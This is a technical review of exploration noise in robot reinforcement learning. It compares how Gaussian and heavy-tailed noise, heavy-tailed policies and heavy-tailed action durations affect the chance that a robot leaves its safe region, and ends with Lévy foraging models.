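Lupu and colleagues combined infrequent decisions with smooth commands. In one experiment, the agent chose one of eight prepared leg movements every half second, picking at random about a quarter of the time. Each movement was a smooth ramp or arc, so a random choice did not shake the motors during the movement. The robot learned to walk at 2–4 cm per second within about an hour.

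## Leaving a stable region by one jump or by many small steps

A partly trained controller pulls the arm back towards its target while the noise pushes it away. The exit time is the time until the arm first leaves its safe region. As the noise gets weaker, the average exit time grows exponentially if the noise is Gaussian, but only as a modest power of the inverse noise scale if the noise has heavy tails.

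The usual model runs in continuous time:

dX = −U′(X) dt + ε dL

X is the arm's position, L is the noise and ε is its scale. The potential U is lowest at the target, and its slope gives the strength of the pull toward it. In the example U = x²/2, with a safe region from −1 to 1, the pull equals the distance from the target. Without noise, that distance shrinks by 63% in one unit of time. U is ½ higher at the edges of the safe region than at the target.

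If L is Brownian motion, the running sum of independent Gaussian pushes, Kramers' law gives the mean exit time. It grows as exp(2ΔU/ε²), where ΔU is the height of the lowest barrier. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, compare this law with their own result for α-stable noise, which has jumps of every size and a tail index α between 0 and 2. They prove that if the edges lie at distances a and b from the target, the mean exit time for small ε is close to

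(α/ε^α) ÷ (1/a^α + 1/b^α)

In the example this is α/(2ε^α). The full version of Kramers' law, adjusted for an arm that can leave by either edge, gives (ε√π/2)·exp(1/ε²).

| ε | Mean exit time, Gaussian | Mean exit time, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18,000 | 4.6 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
| 0.075 | About 10⁷⁶ | 37 |

The growth down each column matters more than the difference across a row, because ε has a slightly different meaning for each noise. Halving ε from 0.3 to 0.15 multiplies the Gaussian exit time by 1.5 × 10¹⁴, or about e³³, and the heavy-tailed exit time by 2.8. The heavy-tailed value of 4.6 is a rough guide, because the formula assumes exits are much rarer than recoveries from ordinary pushes.

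A stronger controller helps only against Gaussian noise. Doubling its pull at ε = 0.3 raises the escape time under Gaussian noise from 18,000 to about 420 million. Under heavy-tailed noise, the main term of the escape time doesn't change, because it depends on the landscape only through the distances to the edges.

With either kind of noise, the exit time is exponentially distributed when ε is small. The probability of leaving during a run of length N is therefore 1 − e^(−N/T), where T is the mean exit time.

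### How the arm gets out

The likelihood of a sequence of standard Gaussian draws depends on the sum of their squares. A single draw of 50 is e^(−1250) times as likely as a draw of zero, while fifty draws of 1 are e^(−25) times as likely as fifty zeros. The noise is therefore much more likely to cover a given distance through many moderate pushes in the same direction than through one very large push.

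Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, derives the most likely exit route for linear systems in discrete time. In the earlier gripper example, there is a wall 5 cm away on either side. Noise moves the gripper 0.1ε cm at each step, where ε is now the noise draw, and the controller removes 1% of the deviation per step. The most likely route to the wall ends with a draw of about 1, and going back in time, each draw is 1% smaller than the one after it. A few hundred draws push the gripper towards the wall, none of them larger than about one standard deviation.

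Jung proves that, as the noise shrinks, the logarithm of the mean exit time approaches

d²/(2 Var(x))

where d is the distance to the edge and Var(x) is the long-run variance of the position. In Jung's simulations of a system with two variables, reducing the noise scale from 0.12 to 0.05 raised the mean exit time from 84 steps to about 6 million. This is a 71,000-fold increase, and the formula predicts 62,000-fold. The times themselves were eight to ten times longer than the exponential alone would give, because the theorem does not determine the factor in front of it.

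With heavy-tailed noise, the arm leaves the stable region in a single jump. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's proof separates the jumps larger than 1/√ε from the rest of the noise. For ε = 0.01 and α = 1.5, these large jumps move the arm by more than 0.1, and one arrives about every 24 units of time. The arm returns close to its target in about five units, and the remaining noise hardly disturbs it between large jumps, so it is usually near the target when the next one arrives. About 1 in 32 large jumps covers the whole distance to an edge, which makes the mean exit time 750 units. The controller's strength makes no difference because the jump is over before the controller can respond.

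Many small steps also give more warning than one jump. A gripper driven by Gaussian noise passes through the positions between its target and the wall, so a monitor that tracks its distance from the wall has time to stop it. Under heavy-tailed noise, the gripper's position looks normal until the jump that takes it out of the stable region.

### Noise with light jumps

Some noise falls between these cases, with large jumps that are rarer than any power law allows. Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2009), in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps*, studied jumps that exceed a size u at a rate of exp(−u^γ), where a larger γ means a lighter tail. The table gives the main term of the natural logarithm of the mean exit time for the same safe region.

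| Noise | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Jumps with γ = 2 | 430 | 920 |
| Jumps with γ = ½ | 10 | 14 |
| α-stable, α = 1.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

The arm is more likely to leave the stable region by one large jump when γ < 1, and by several smaller jumps, somewhat as under Gaussian noise, when γ > 1. The jumps must add up to 1/ε for the arm to leave, and a combination of jumps x₁, x₂, … has a probability of roughly exp(−(x₁^γ + x₂^γ + …)). Suppose the total must be 10. With γ = ½, the exponent is −3.2 for one jump of 10 and −4.5 for two jumps of 5, so one jump is more likely. With γ = 2, the exponent is −100 for one jump and −50 for two, so two jumps are more likely.

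Even so, the exit times never behave as they do under Gaussian noise, however large γ is. They still depend on the distance to the edge and not on the height of the barrier. This is because the jumps arrive at random moments, so many can occasionally occur within a very short time. A learning algorithm draws its noise once per step, which rules this out. With one draw per step and γ above 1, the logarithm of the exit time grows as ε^(−γ), and Jung's result is the case γ = 2.

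Gaussian-type behaviour also returns in continuous time if the jumps become more frequent as they become smaller. de Oliveira Gomes and Högele (2019), in *The Kramers problem for SDEs driven by small, accelerated Lévy noise*, make the jump size proportional to ε and the jump rate proportional to 1/ε. The variance of the noise per unit time is then proportional to ε, and the logarithm of the exit time grows as 1/ε, the same relation between variance and exit time as in Kramers' law. Their theorem requires light-tailed jumps. With a power-law tail of α = 1.5, making the jumps a hundred times smaller and a hundred times as frequent reduces the rate of single-jump exits only tenfold.

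### When the motors limit the jump

A real arm's motors limit how far it can move in one step. Wang and Rhee (2026), in *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, analyse heavy-tailed noise in discrete time when no step can be longer than b. They mainly apply their theorem to neural-network training with clipped gradients, where leaving the region means leaving a local optimum in parameter space. The theorem is general, though, and allows the noise distribution to depend on the current state, as it does in a policy that sets its own σ(s).

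In one dimension, the smallest number of steps that can cover the distance d is J = d/b, rounded up. If the motors can move the gripper 2 cm per step and the wall is 5 cm away, J is 3. The gripper then needs three large draws in the same direction before the controller has pulled it back. For a tail index above 1, the mean number of steps until exit grows as

η^(−(1 + J(α − 1)))

where η scales both the controller's pull and the noise at each step. With α = 1.5, halving η multiplies the exit time by 2.8 if one jump is enough, by 5.7 if it takes three and by 64 if it takes ten. Since J is a whole number, lowering the limit from 2.6 cm to 2.4 cm changes this growth rate, while lowering it from 2.4 cm to 2 cm does not.

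Wang and Rhee simulated a system with α = 1.2 whose nearest edge was 0.64 away, using 20 runs for each setting. The exit times grew as predicted. When steps were limited to 0.28 (J = 3) and η was at its smallest, some runs had still not left after 50 million steps.

In exploration, the designer usually shrinks the noise and leaves the controller alone. The probability of a large draw then falls in proportion to ε^α, and an exit requires J such draws close together, so the exit time should grow as ε^(−αJ). For α = 1.5 and J = 3, halving the noise makes exits about 23 times rarer. A motor limit therefore restores much of the benefit of reducing heavy-tailed noise, provided the arm stays several full-strength steps away from anything it could hit.

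### Correlated noise and what to hold fixed

Correlated Gaussian noise also pushes the arm out of the stable region in many small steps. Under autoregressive noise, the gripper's position follows a second-order autoregressive process. Jung's theorem covers such processes, so the exit time again depends on the long-run variance of the position. With a controller that removes 10% of the deviation per step, the logarithm of the mean exit time is about 237 for white noise and 25 for noise that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step.

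Many physics papers nevertheless report that correlation in the noise slows escape. *Stability measures in metastable states with Gaussian colored noise* (Fiasconaro and Spagnolo, 2018) simulated a particle near a valley with one open side and concluded that coloured (time-correlated) noise delays its escape. *Enhancement of the escape time in metastable states with colored noise* (Fiasconaro, Valenti and Spagnolo) had found the same with correlation times up to 100.

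The disagreement comes mainly from what the researchers hold fixed when they change the correlation. Suppose that the noise has variance v and that its correlation falls by a factor of e over a time τ, measured in units of the arm's recovery time. In the valley U = x²/2, the variance of the arm's position is

Var(x) = vτ/(1 + τ)

At fixed v, this rises with τ. Physicists usually fix the intensity D = vτ instead, which measures how far the noise would carry a free particle in the long run. In terms of D, the same variance is

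Var(x) = D/(1 + τ)

and this falls with τ. *The most probable path of Active Ornstein-Uhlenbeck particles* (2022) expresses the second result as a spring that becomes effectively stiffer as the correlation time grows.

Fixing D makes sense in physics because the noise then becomes ordinary white noise as τ approaches zero. At fixed v, its effect would vanish in that limit because the increasingly rapid reversals cancel out. But at fixed D, pushes with a longer correlation time are also weaker. Multiplying τ by 100 divides their typical size by 10. Robot studies normally rescale every noise colour to the same variance, so correlated pushes are as strong as white ones but last longer and carry the arm farther, as in López and Cruz's simulations.

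A third choice with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise is to lower the return rate without changing the scale of the fresh noise, which raises both the correlation time τ and the variance v. *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation* writes the noise in this form and concludes that shorter correlation times require larger noise intensities to move a system from one valley to another.

To show how much the choice matters, the table gives Jung's estimate of the logarithm of the mean exit time, d²/(2 Var(x)), for an edge at distance d = 1. All three columns describe the same noise at τ = 1, with v = 0.1.

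| τ | Variance fixed | Intensity fixed | Scale of fresh noise fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 5.5 | 550 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 0.55 |

For a designer who changes only the noise colour in a standard algorithm, the first column applies. Someone who takes an intensity-based result from physics as a reason to prefer red noise would be using the second column, and would get the direction wrong. (At 0.55 the estimate no longer describes a rare event, since the arm is outside its safe region much of the time.)

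The two sets of simulations support the second column only loosely, because they started the particle just outside the valley, on the slope leading away from it, and part of the delay came from noise that pushed the particle back in. Fiasconaro and Spagnolo add that at very low intensities, particles already inside should escape more easily with coloured noise than with white.

For a heavy body with inertia, the result is less simple even at fixed variance. *The generalized Kramers' theory for nonequilibrium open one-dimensional systems* gives the effective strength of the noise near the bottom of the valley, in a formula for external coloured noise, as

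D/(1 + γτ + ω²τ²)

where γ is now the friction and ω the natural frequency of the valley. This falls with τ at fixed D. Substituting D = vτ gives a strength that rises until τ = 1/ω and falls afterwards, so noise of intermediate correlation is the most dangerous, as it was for the load swinging from a cable. *Dynamics and escape of active particles in a harmonic trap* (2019) reports a similar peak in a particle's kinetic energy. When the correlation time is very long, the force merely shifts the particle's resting point.

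### Atoms in a trap

*Heating and Escape of Confined Atoms Subject to Colored Noise* (Ryan, Jonas and Monroe, October 2026) examines a system with almost no friction. An electric or optical trap holds an atom in a valley, and a noisy force adds energy until the atom escapes. The trap is softer towards its edge, so the atom oscillates more slowly as it gains energy.

Ryan and colleagues normalised the noise differently again, fixing its power at the frequency of the atom's smallest oscillations, which experimenters can measure. With this normalisation, the predicted escape time for β = 4 noise is about 0.59 times that for white noise. Their simulations, which went up to β = 2, showed the same trend. Redder noise has more power at the low frequencies that the atom reaches just before it escapes.

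Very slow noise also exerts a force that stays almost constant over many oscillations, which tilts the whole valley and lowers the barrier on one side. In one example, the atom completed about a thousand oscillations before escaping, and the estimated tilt still shortened its escape time by 14%. A strong enough constant force removes the valley. With red noise, lowering the minimum frequency while holding power near the trap frequency fixed increases the total variance without limit, so the tilt eventually dominates. Rescaling exploration noise to unit variance limits the tilt.

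Ryan and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which ions escaped from a very small trap within about 0.1 seconds, at least a hundred times faster than expected from white noise. Noise colour alone could explain this only if β were about 500 or more, but measured values usually lie between 1 and 3. A stray electric field that tilted the trap could explain it, but the group does not claim to have identified the cause.

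The exponential growth of escape time in Kramers' law depends on friction or a controller that removes the energy the noise adds. Without friction, they find that the mean escape time under white noise is 2mΔ/S, where m is the atom's mass, Δ is the depth of the trap and S is the power of the noise. Halving the size of the force divides S by four, so the atom lasts only four times as long.

### Turning the noise down during training

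When a controller holds the arm in place, reducing the noise improves safety a great deal if the noise has light tails, but only a little if it has heavy tails. With the 1% controller, walls 5 cm away and Gaussian noise of 0.1 cm per step, the gripper reaches a wall about once in 10¹² steps. Halving the noise reduces this to about once in 10⁴⁴ steps. If the noise instead follows a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance, and the motors can carry out any draw, the gripper reaches a wall about once in 300,000 steps. Halving the noise then reduces the rate only eightfold, to about once in 2.4 million steps. With this heavy-tailed noise, a training run of a million steps would almost certainly include a collision at the original scale and would still have about a one in three chance of one at half the scale.

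The advantage of light tails depends on the policy correcting deviations, which it may be unable to do early in training. If nothing pulls the gripper back, it hits a wall after about 2,500 steps on average under Gaussian noise of 0.1 cm per step. Halving the noise multiplies this time by four, to about 10,000 steps, while halving α-stable noise with α = 1.5 multiplies the time to collision by 2.8. If the policy pushes the gripper away from its target, so that deviations grow by 5% per step, halving either kind of noise typically delays the collision by only about 14 steps.

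## Policies that draw actions or durations from heavy-tailed distributions

Several research groups have given agents heavy-tailed noise because it helps an agent stuck on a poor reward find a better one far away. Some draw the size of each action from a heavy-tailed distribution, and others draw how long the agent repeats an action.

### Why a Gaussian policy settles for a nearby reward

Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* with a simulated car in a valley between two hills. Reaching the goal on the lower hill, at position 2.667, gives a reward of 10, while reaching the goal on the higher hill, at −4, gives 500. The car starts at 2.26, about 0.4 units from the smaller reward and 6.3 from the larger. The action sets the car's speed, and each step incurs a penalty equal to the square of the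 action.

Bedi and colleagues study policy gradient algorithms, which run the policy and then shift its parameters to make better-rewarded actions more likely. A Gaussian policy soon finds the goal worth 10, and its mean moves towards the actions that reach it. Nearly all later draws fall close to this mean, so the car seldom travels far enough to find the reward of 500. If the algorithm also learns σ, the policy can narrow, which makes finding that reward even less likely. In *q-Exponential Family For Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Shah and colleagues (2024) saw a Gaussian policy shrink to almost a single action within the first tenth of training on another mountain-car task.

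A Cauchy policy keeps trying actions far from its mean. In one experiment, Bedi and colleagues compared a Cauchy policy with a Gaussian one, giving both a scale of 3 and limiting actions to the range from −20 to 20. With a mean of zero, the Cauchy policy would choose an action at one of these limits in 9.5% of steps, and the Gaussian policy in about 3 steps out of 100 billion. The Cauchy policy earned far more, while the Gaussian policy stayed with a poor reward. In a test episode after training, the Cauchy policy still relied on a few extreme actions.

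These actions incur large penalties even in a task where nothing can break. If the penalty applies after the action is limited, it averages about 68 per step for the Cauchy policy and 9 for the Gaussian. Without the limit, the Cauchy policy's average penalty would be infinite, because a Cauchy distribution has no finite variance.

### Learning from extreme actions

In each update, a policy gradient algorithm multiplies rewards by the score, which is the derivative of the action's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. For an action a, a mean μ and a scale σ, the score for the mean is

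(a − μ)/σ² for a Gaussian policy

2(a − μ)/(σ² + (a − μ)²) for a Cauchy policy

With σ = 1, an action ten units from the mean has a score of 10 under the Gaussian but only 0.2 under the Cauchy. A Cauchy policy takes many extreme actions but learns little from each. If such an action drives the arm into the wall and earns a penalty, the Cauchy policy's mean moves away from it only a fiftieth as far as a Gaussian policy's would. Kobayashi (2019), in *Student-t policy in reinforcement learning to acquire global optimum of robot control*, counts this robustness to outliers as an advantage, because one unusual result cannot pull the policy into a poor solution.

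Bedi and colleagues warn that heavy-tailed policies can make gradients unbounded and abrupt, which breaks the usual convergence proofs because they assume that the score is bounded and changes smoothly with the parameters. A Gaussian policy already violates the bound, since its score grows with the distance from the mean, while a Cauchy policy's score for the mean never exceeds 1/σ. Policies with a density proportional to exp(−|a − μ|^α/σ^α), where α lies between 1 and 2, fall between the two. Their score grows without limit and also changes infinitely fast at the mean.

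To cover all these cases, Bedi and colleagues require only that the average squared score be finite, and they allow a weaker kind of smoothness with an exponent β. They prove that the number of updates sufficient to bring the gradient down to a size ζ grows as

(1/ζ)^(1 + 1/β)

where β is at most α − 1. A tenfold smaller gradient then requires 100 times as many updates with α = 2, the Gaussian case, and 1,000 times as many with α = 1.5. On a real robot, more updates would mean more episodes with exploration noise. The theorem needs β to be above zero, so it does not cover the Cauchy policy (α = 1) that the experiments used.

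### Escape from a local optimum

Slow convergence matters less if the agent would have converged to the wrong solution. Bedi and colleagues therefore also analyse how long training stays near a local optimum, a set of parameters that no small change can improve. They model training as

dθ = ∇J(θ) dt + ε dL

where θ is the list of policy parameters, J is the expected return and L is α-stable noise in the gradient estimates. This is the exit-time model from the previous section with the parameters in place of the arm's position, and their theorem on escape times follows the same pattern. Under heavy-tailed noise, the escape time depends on the width of the peak and not on its height, so training escapes quickly from narrow peaks and spends longer on wide ones. The nearer edge is also the likelier way out: with α = 1.5, if one edge is twice as far away as the other, training leaves by the nearer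 one about 74% of the time.

The theorem is about a policy's parameters escaping a local optimum, which is desirable. It does not cover a machine leaving its safe region, which may be a catastrophe. Time in the theorem is measured in training updates, and a jump is a change in the policy. The arm can hit a wall without any change in its parameters, and the parameters can also jump when the arm isn't moving.

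A large jump in the parameters changes the arm's behaviour in many states at once and could replace a policy that avoids the wall with one that does not. The arm would then behave badly until training corrected the policy, even if each action contained little noise.

The theorem also assumes that a heavy-tailed policy makes the noise in the gradient estimates correspondingly heavy-tailed. In a simple game called 1D Mario, Bedi and colleagues estimated the gradient's tail index at about 0.2 with a Cauchy policy and 1 with a Gaussian one. The Cauchy policy produced the heavier tail, but the Gaussian result is far from the value of 2 that Gaussian noise would give. If rewards are bounded and discounted and σ is fixed, every gradient estimate from a Cauchy policy is bounded because the policy's score is bounded. A power law can then describe these estimates only over a limited range.

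### Making heavy-tailed training stable

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies*, tested Cauchy policies on tasks with sparse rewards, where most actions earn nothing. Simply replacing the Gaussian with a Cauchy made training unstable, with returns that varied widely between runs. They added momentum-based gradient tracking, which carries information from one update to the next. Their update rule simplifies to

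gₖ = Gₖ + (1 − β)(gₖ₋₁ − G′ₖ)

Here gₖ is the gradient the algorithm follows, Gₖ and G′ₖ are fresh estimates for the current and previous policies, and β is now the momentum setting. If the two estimates contain similar errors, the errors largely cancel.

The errors cancel only if the two episodes behind these estimates share most of their randomness. If the estimates' errors were independent and equally large, the variance of the tracked gradient would settle at about 4.6 times that of a fresh estimate for β = 0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the estimates are close when the two policies are close, and leave a theoretical analysis to later work. The method also needs two episodes per update, which on a real robot would double the exposure to Cauchy noise.

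In their experiments, the tracked version earned the highest returns on three tasks:

- In 1D Mario, the agent starts 0.9 units from a coin and can move at most 0.1 per step. No single jump can reach the coin, so the Cauchy policy's advantage there must come from frequent large steps.
- In the mountain-car task with rewards of 10 and 500, it again had to leave the nearby reward.
- In a sparse pendulum task, it earned a reward only when the pendulum was within two degrees of a set angle.

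They also trained the one-legged Hopper, rewarding it only after it had moved two units forward. With access to demonstrations, the Cauchy method began earning higher rewards in about half as many iterations as LOGO, an existing method built to use demonstrations. After 400 iterations, the Cauchy policy hopped for 500 steps and a Gaussian policy for 50. These figures describe the policies after training. They could also have counted falls during training in the same simulations, since a fall ends the episode.

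In *HTRON*, Weerakoon, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) used a Cauchy policy to steer a wheeled robot outdoors. They note that the policy often takes extreme actions even when it is already close to the best behaviour. To stabilise training, they clipped the gradients, used an adaptive optimiser and limited the robot's commanded speeds. The reward included a penalty of 100 for coming too close to an obstacle.

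Weerakoon and colleagues gave the Cauchy and Gaussian policies the same scale, 0.25, with speeds between −1 and 1. At a mean of zero, the Cauchy policy produces a full-speed command in 16% of draws and the Gaussian in about 1 in 16,000. Doubling the Gaussian's scale would raise its rate to 4.6%, but they found that this made training less stable without making it faster. On average, the trained Cauchy policy had a 34% higher success rate than the other methods and a 25% lower elevation cost, a measure of how much steep ground the robot crossed. They trained it in a simulator before transferring it to a real Husky robot, so the early training could not damage the hardware.

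### Student-t policies and bounded alternatives

A Student-t policy lets the designer set how heavy the tail is by choosing the degrees of freedom, ν. The tail index equals ν. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

Kobayashi tested the heavy-tailed policy in four robot simulations, and it outperformed a Gaussian policy in all of them. Two of the tasks penalised falls. In one, a humanoid balanced on a board on top of a cylinder, earning up to 1 per step and losing 100 if the board touched the ground. One failure therefore cancelled the reward from at least 100 steps, so a higher return suggests fewer failures or longer periods of balance. In the other, a robot riding on a ball had to find its way around a table and chairs that it could not perceive. It lost only 1 for falling over, so the return in that task is a much weaker indicator of safety.

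Zhu and colleagues let the algorithm learn ν along with the policy's mean and scale. They compared policies in 12 settings, pairing three classic control tasks with four algorithm variants. The Student-t policy learned better than the Gaussian in 75% of the settings and was the best policy in five, while the Gaussian was best in one. On a simulated walking robot trained from recorded data, the learned tails were heavy for some joints and nearly Gaussian for others. A designer using this method therefore can't know the rate of extreme actions before training, and the rate for each joint can change as the agent learns.

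Their comparison also included a policy with no tails at all. Its density is proportional to

1 − (a − μ)²/(2σ²)

wherever this is positive, and zero elsewhere, so it never draws an action more than 1.41σ from its mean. It learned better than the Gaussian in 66% of the settings. Heavy tails are therefore not the only way to improve on a Gaussian. This policy did poorly when trained on recorded data, however, because many recorded actions fell outside the range to which it gave any probability. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the bounded range may reduce safety concerns, but they did not measure this.

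### Heavy-tailed durations

A policy can also draw the duration of an action from a heavy-tailed distribution. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) starts from ε-greedy exploration, a common method for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. At each step, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its policy. Long movements in one direction are rare because each random action is independent of the last.

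In their version, the agent still chooses a random action with probability ε, but repeats it for n steps, where the probability of n is proportional to n^(−μ). They used μ = 2 in most experiments. At that value, about 61% of the repeats last one step, 6.4% last at least ten, and 0.6% last at least 100. The tail index is 1, as for the Cauchy distribution, so the average duration is infinite unless something cuts the repeats short.

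The value of ε understates how much the agent explores. When repeats are capped at 1,000 steps, they last about 4.5 steps on average, so an agent with ε = 1% spends about 4.4% of its time repeating random actions.

Dabney and colleagues compared exponential, uniform and power-law distributions for how long an action repeats, using a chain of states where the agent has to pass small rewards to reach larger ones. The power law gave the best balance between short and long repeats. On 57 Atari video games, it raised the R2D2 agent's median score, measured relative to human play, from 16.4 to 17.8. It also reduced the agent's average shortfall from 0.102 to 0.077 in games where people did better. Rewarding the agent for novelty instead lowered the median to 11.1.

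They expected their method to do worse among obstacles that end an episode, such as mines in a grid. They also warned that an agent could spend thousands of steps running into a wall. In a game, running into a wall wastes time and dying restarts the episode, but a robot arm that pushes against a wall for thousands of steps could burn out its motors.

Lee, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to a simulated robot arm learning ten tasks at once. Their algorithm draws a duration c from a Pareto distribution, with

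P(c > x) = (1 + x)^(−α)

If c is 1 or less, the arm takes a single ordinary action. If c is above 1, it repeats one action for c steps, rounded down. That action comes from the policy for a related task that the arm already performs with some success or, before any task reaches that level, from the policy for the current task. The success rate on the current task sets α, so exploration becomes shorter and rarer as the arm improves.

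| Success rate | α | Draws that start a repeat | Draws that start a repeat of 20 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 25% | 1 in 440 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 5.6% | 1 in 320,000 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.05% | Practically none |

Above 10%, the algorithm switches off the repeats. Long repeats therefore occur mostly when the arm is least competent, which is also when a real arm would be least able to recover from them.

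The method's success rate was nearly ten percentage points higher than that of the ordinary SAC version over 20 million steps and three random seeds. Removing the repeats hurt performance more than removing any other component. Lee and colleagues also found that heavier tails brought the gripper closer to both the object and the goal, but they did not measure how close it came to anything it should have avoided.

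### One extreme action or one long repeat

Suppose the arm's gripper moves along a line with a wall on one side, and its policy does nothing. The gripper can explore by making one jump of random size, or by choosing a direction at random and repeating a 1 cm step. The table gives the probability that a single jump or series of repeats reaches the wall.

| Exploration | Wall 5 cm away | 20 cm | 100 cm |
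|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian jump, σ = 1 cm | 3 in 10 million | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| One Cauchy jump, scale 1 cm | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.32% |
| 1 cm steps, power-law duration with μ = 2 | 6.7% | 1.6% | 0.31% |
| 1 cm steps, geometric duration with mean 4.5 | 18% | 0.42% | 8 in a trillion |

The Cauchy jump and the power-law repeat are almost equally dangerous at every distance from the wall, because both have a tail index of 1. Geometric repeats, which have the same chance of ending after every step, are more dangerous near the wall but practically harmless a metre away.

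Limiting the size of each action prevents large single jumps but not long repeats of small actions. If the motors can move the gripper at most 5 cm per step, no single jump can reach a wall 20 cm away. A long repeat with steps of at most 1 cm is just as dangerous as before, because every step is already below the limit.

A separate monitor could stop the gripper during a long repeat, as it could during any gradual drift. The policy can't, because neither method uses the policy's output until the repeat ends. If correlated noise is added to the policy's action instead, a competent policy can counteract the drift at every step.

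A designer can limit the duration as well as the size. With a limit of ten steps, the gripper can reach a wall 20 cm away in two repeats only if both last all ten steps and go in the same direction. The probability is about 1 in 1,000 for any two successive repeats. Dabney and colleagues also suggest ending a repeat early if the agent's estimate of future reward changes unexpectedly, but they did not test this.

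### Evidence on unsafe actions

None of these studies of heavy-tailed actions or durations appears to have counted unsafe actions during training. More recent work on policies with a bounded range has mostly looked at learning and bias instead.

The Beta distribution is the usual bounded choice. It produces values between 0 and 1, which the designer rescales to the motor's range. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) used it to train a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, citing concern that an overly aggressive policy could damage the hardware. *SOMA* (2026) used it for a four-legged robot that handles stacks of objects, because clipping a Gaussian concentrates probability at the limits and can stall learning there.

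Clipping can also shift the average action. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) measured this on a simulated human body, where about a quarter of the muscle commands were close to zero. Clipping removed the negative half of the noise around those commands, which raised their average from 0.0185 to 0.050. Beta noise had no such bias. If zero is the safest command for a motor, clipped noise moves the average command away from the safest value.

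A bounded action can still be unsafe. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) found that a Beta policy could stay within the actuator limits and still take the agent into states unlike those in its training demonstrations. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) starts from a controller assumed to stay in the safe region and adds Gaussian noise clipped to the valid range of actions. The clipping only ensures that the motor can execute the command, so protection against collisions depends on the assumption about the controller.

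*SafeExplorer* (2026) counted how often a simulated two-legged runner fell during training at different levels of Gaussian action noise. The noise was added to both the main policy and a recovery policy that takes over in dangerous states. Over ten random seeds, the runner fell an average of 164 times without added noise, 182 times with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, 388 times with 0.10 and 1,659 times with 0.20. The counts varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 1,807 falls at the highest noise level, so a comparison of tail shapes would probably need many more runs.

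*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reduced both the frequency and the severity of safety violations during training. Its method switches to recovery behaviour when the distribution of costs departs from a safe reference, especially in its tail. The paper addresses the tail of the costs rather than the tail of the action noise. Rare, enormous costs can occur without heavy-tailed noise, for example when a Gaussian policy acts near a cliff. Heavy-tailed noise can also produce no costs at all, as when a clipped Cauchy policy acts in an empty room.

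## Lévy foraging models and what they imply about hazards

Biologists and physicists have long used heavy-tailed movement to model animals searching for food without knowing where it is. Their models give the time a random walker takes to find something. A robot that moves at random can run into a hazard the same way an animal finds food.

The usual model is the Lévy walk, named after the mathematician Paul Lévy. The walker moves in a straight line at constant speed, turns in a random direction and moves again. Above some minimum length, the probability density of a move of length l is proportional to

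l^(−μ)

with μ between 1 and 3. The tail index is μ − 1, so the moves of a Lévy walk with μ = 2 have the same tail as the Cauchy distribution. When μ is close to 1, very long moves dominate and the path is almost straight. When μ is 3 or more, the walk resembles Brownian motion over long distances.

A Lévy flight has the same distribution of step lengths as a Lévy walk, but its jumps are instantaneous. *Lévy walks* (Zaburdaev, Denisov and Klafter, 2014) explains that physicists introduced the finite speed because real objects cannot cross arbitrary distances instantly. After a time t, a Lévy walker with speed v is at most vt from its starting point. It also meets whatever lies along its route, whereas a flight jumps over anything in between. Dabney and colleagues' power-law repeats amount to a Lévy walk, while unlimited Cauchy jumps are a flight.

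### The 1999 model

In 1999, Gandhimohan Viswanathan and colleagues proposed the model behind most later work. Klages (2018), in *Search for Food of Birds, Fish and Insects*, sets out its rules. Point targets lie scattered at random over a plane, and the walker repeats these steps:

1. If a target lies within the vision distance r, go straight to it.
2. Otherwise, choose a random direction and draw a length from the power law.
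3. Move that far while looking for targets, and end the move early if one comes into view.

The efficiency is the number of targets found divided by the distance travelled. It depends on R = λ/r, where λ is the average straight-line distance a walker would travel before finding a target.

If the walker consumes each target, as a monkey eats a fruit, it needs about R^(μ−1) moves to find the next one. Papachristos and Alexis (2018) use this formula in *Lévy Flight Foraging Hypothesis-based Autonomous Memoryless Search Under Sparse Rewards*, a search method for flying robots. If the target remains, like a flower that refills with nectar, the walker starts its next search right beside it and needs only about R^((μ−1)/2) moves. Zhao, Jurdak and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Lévy-flight foraging in a finite landscape*, give this second formula and one for the average length of a move. If moves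 are at least r long and end after at most λ, the average simplifies to

r(R^(2−μ) − μ + 1)/(2 − μ)

or r(1 + ln R) when μ = 2. Multiplying the number of moves by their average length gives the distance per target. The table shows it in units of r for R = 10,000, leaving out constant factors in the number of moves.

| μ | Targets that can be revisited | Targets that the walker consumes |
|---|---|---|
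| Near 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200 million |

When targets can be revisited, very long moves carry the walker away before it can find the nearby target again, and very short moves make it retrace its steps. A value of μ near 2 balances these two effects. If the walker consumes its targets, none are left nearby, and moving in straight lines is best.

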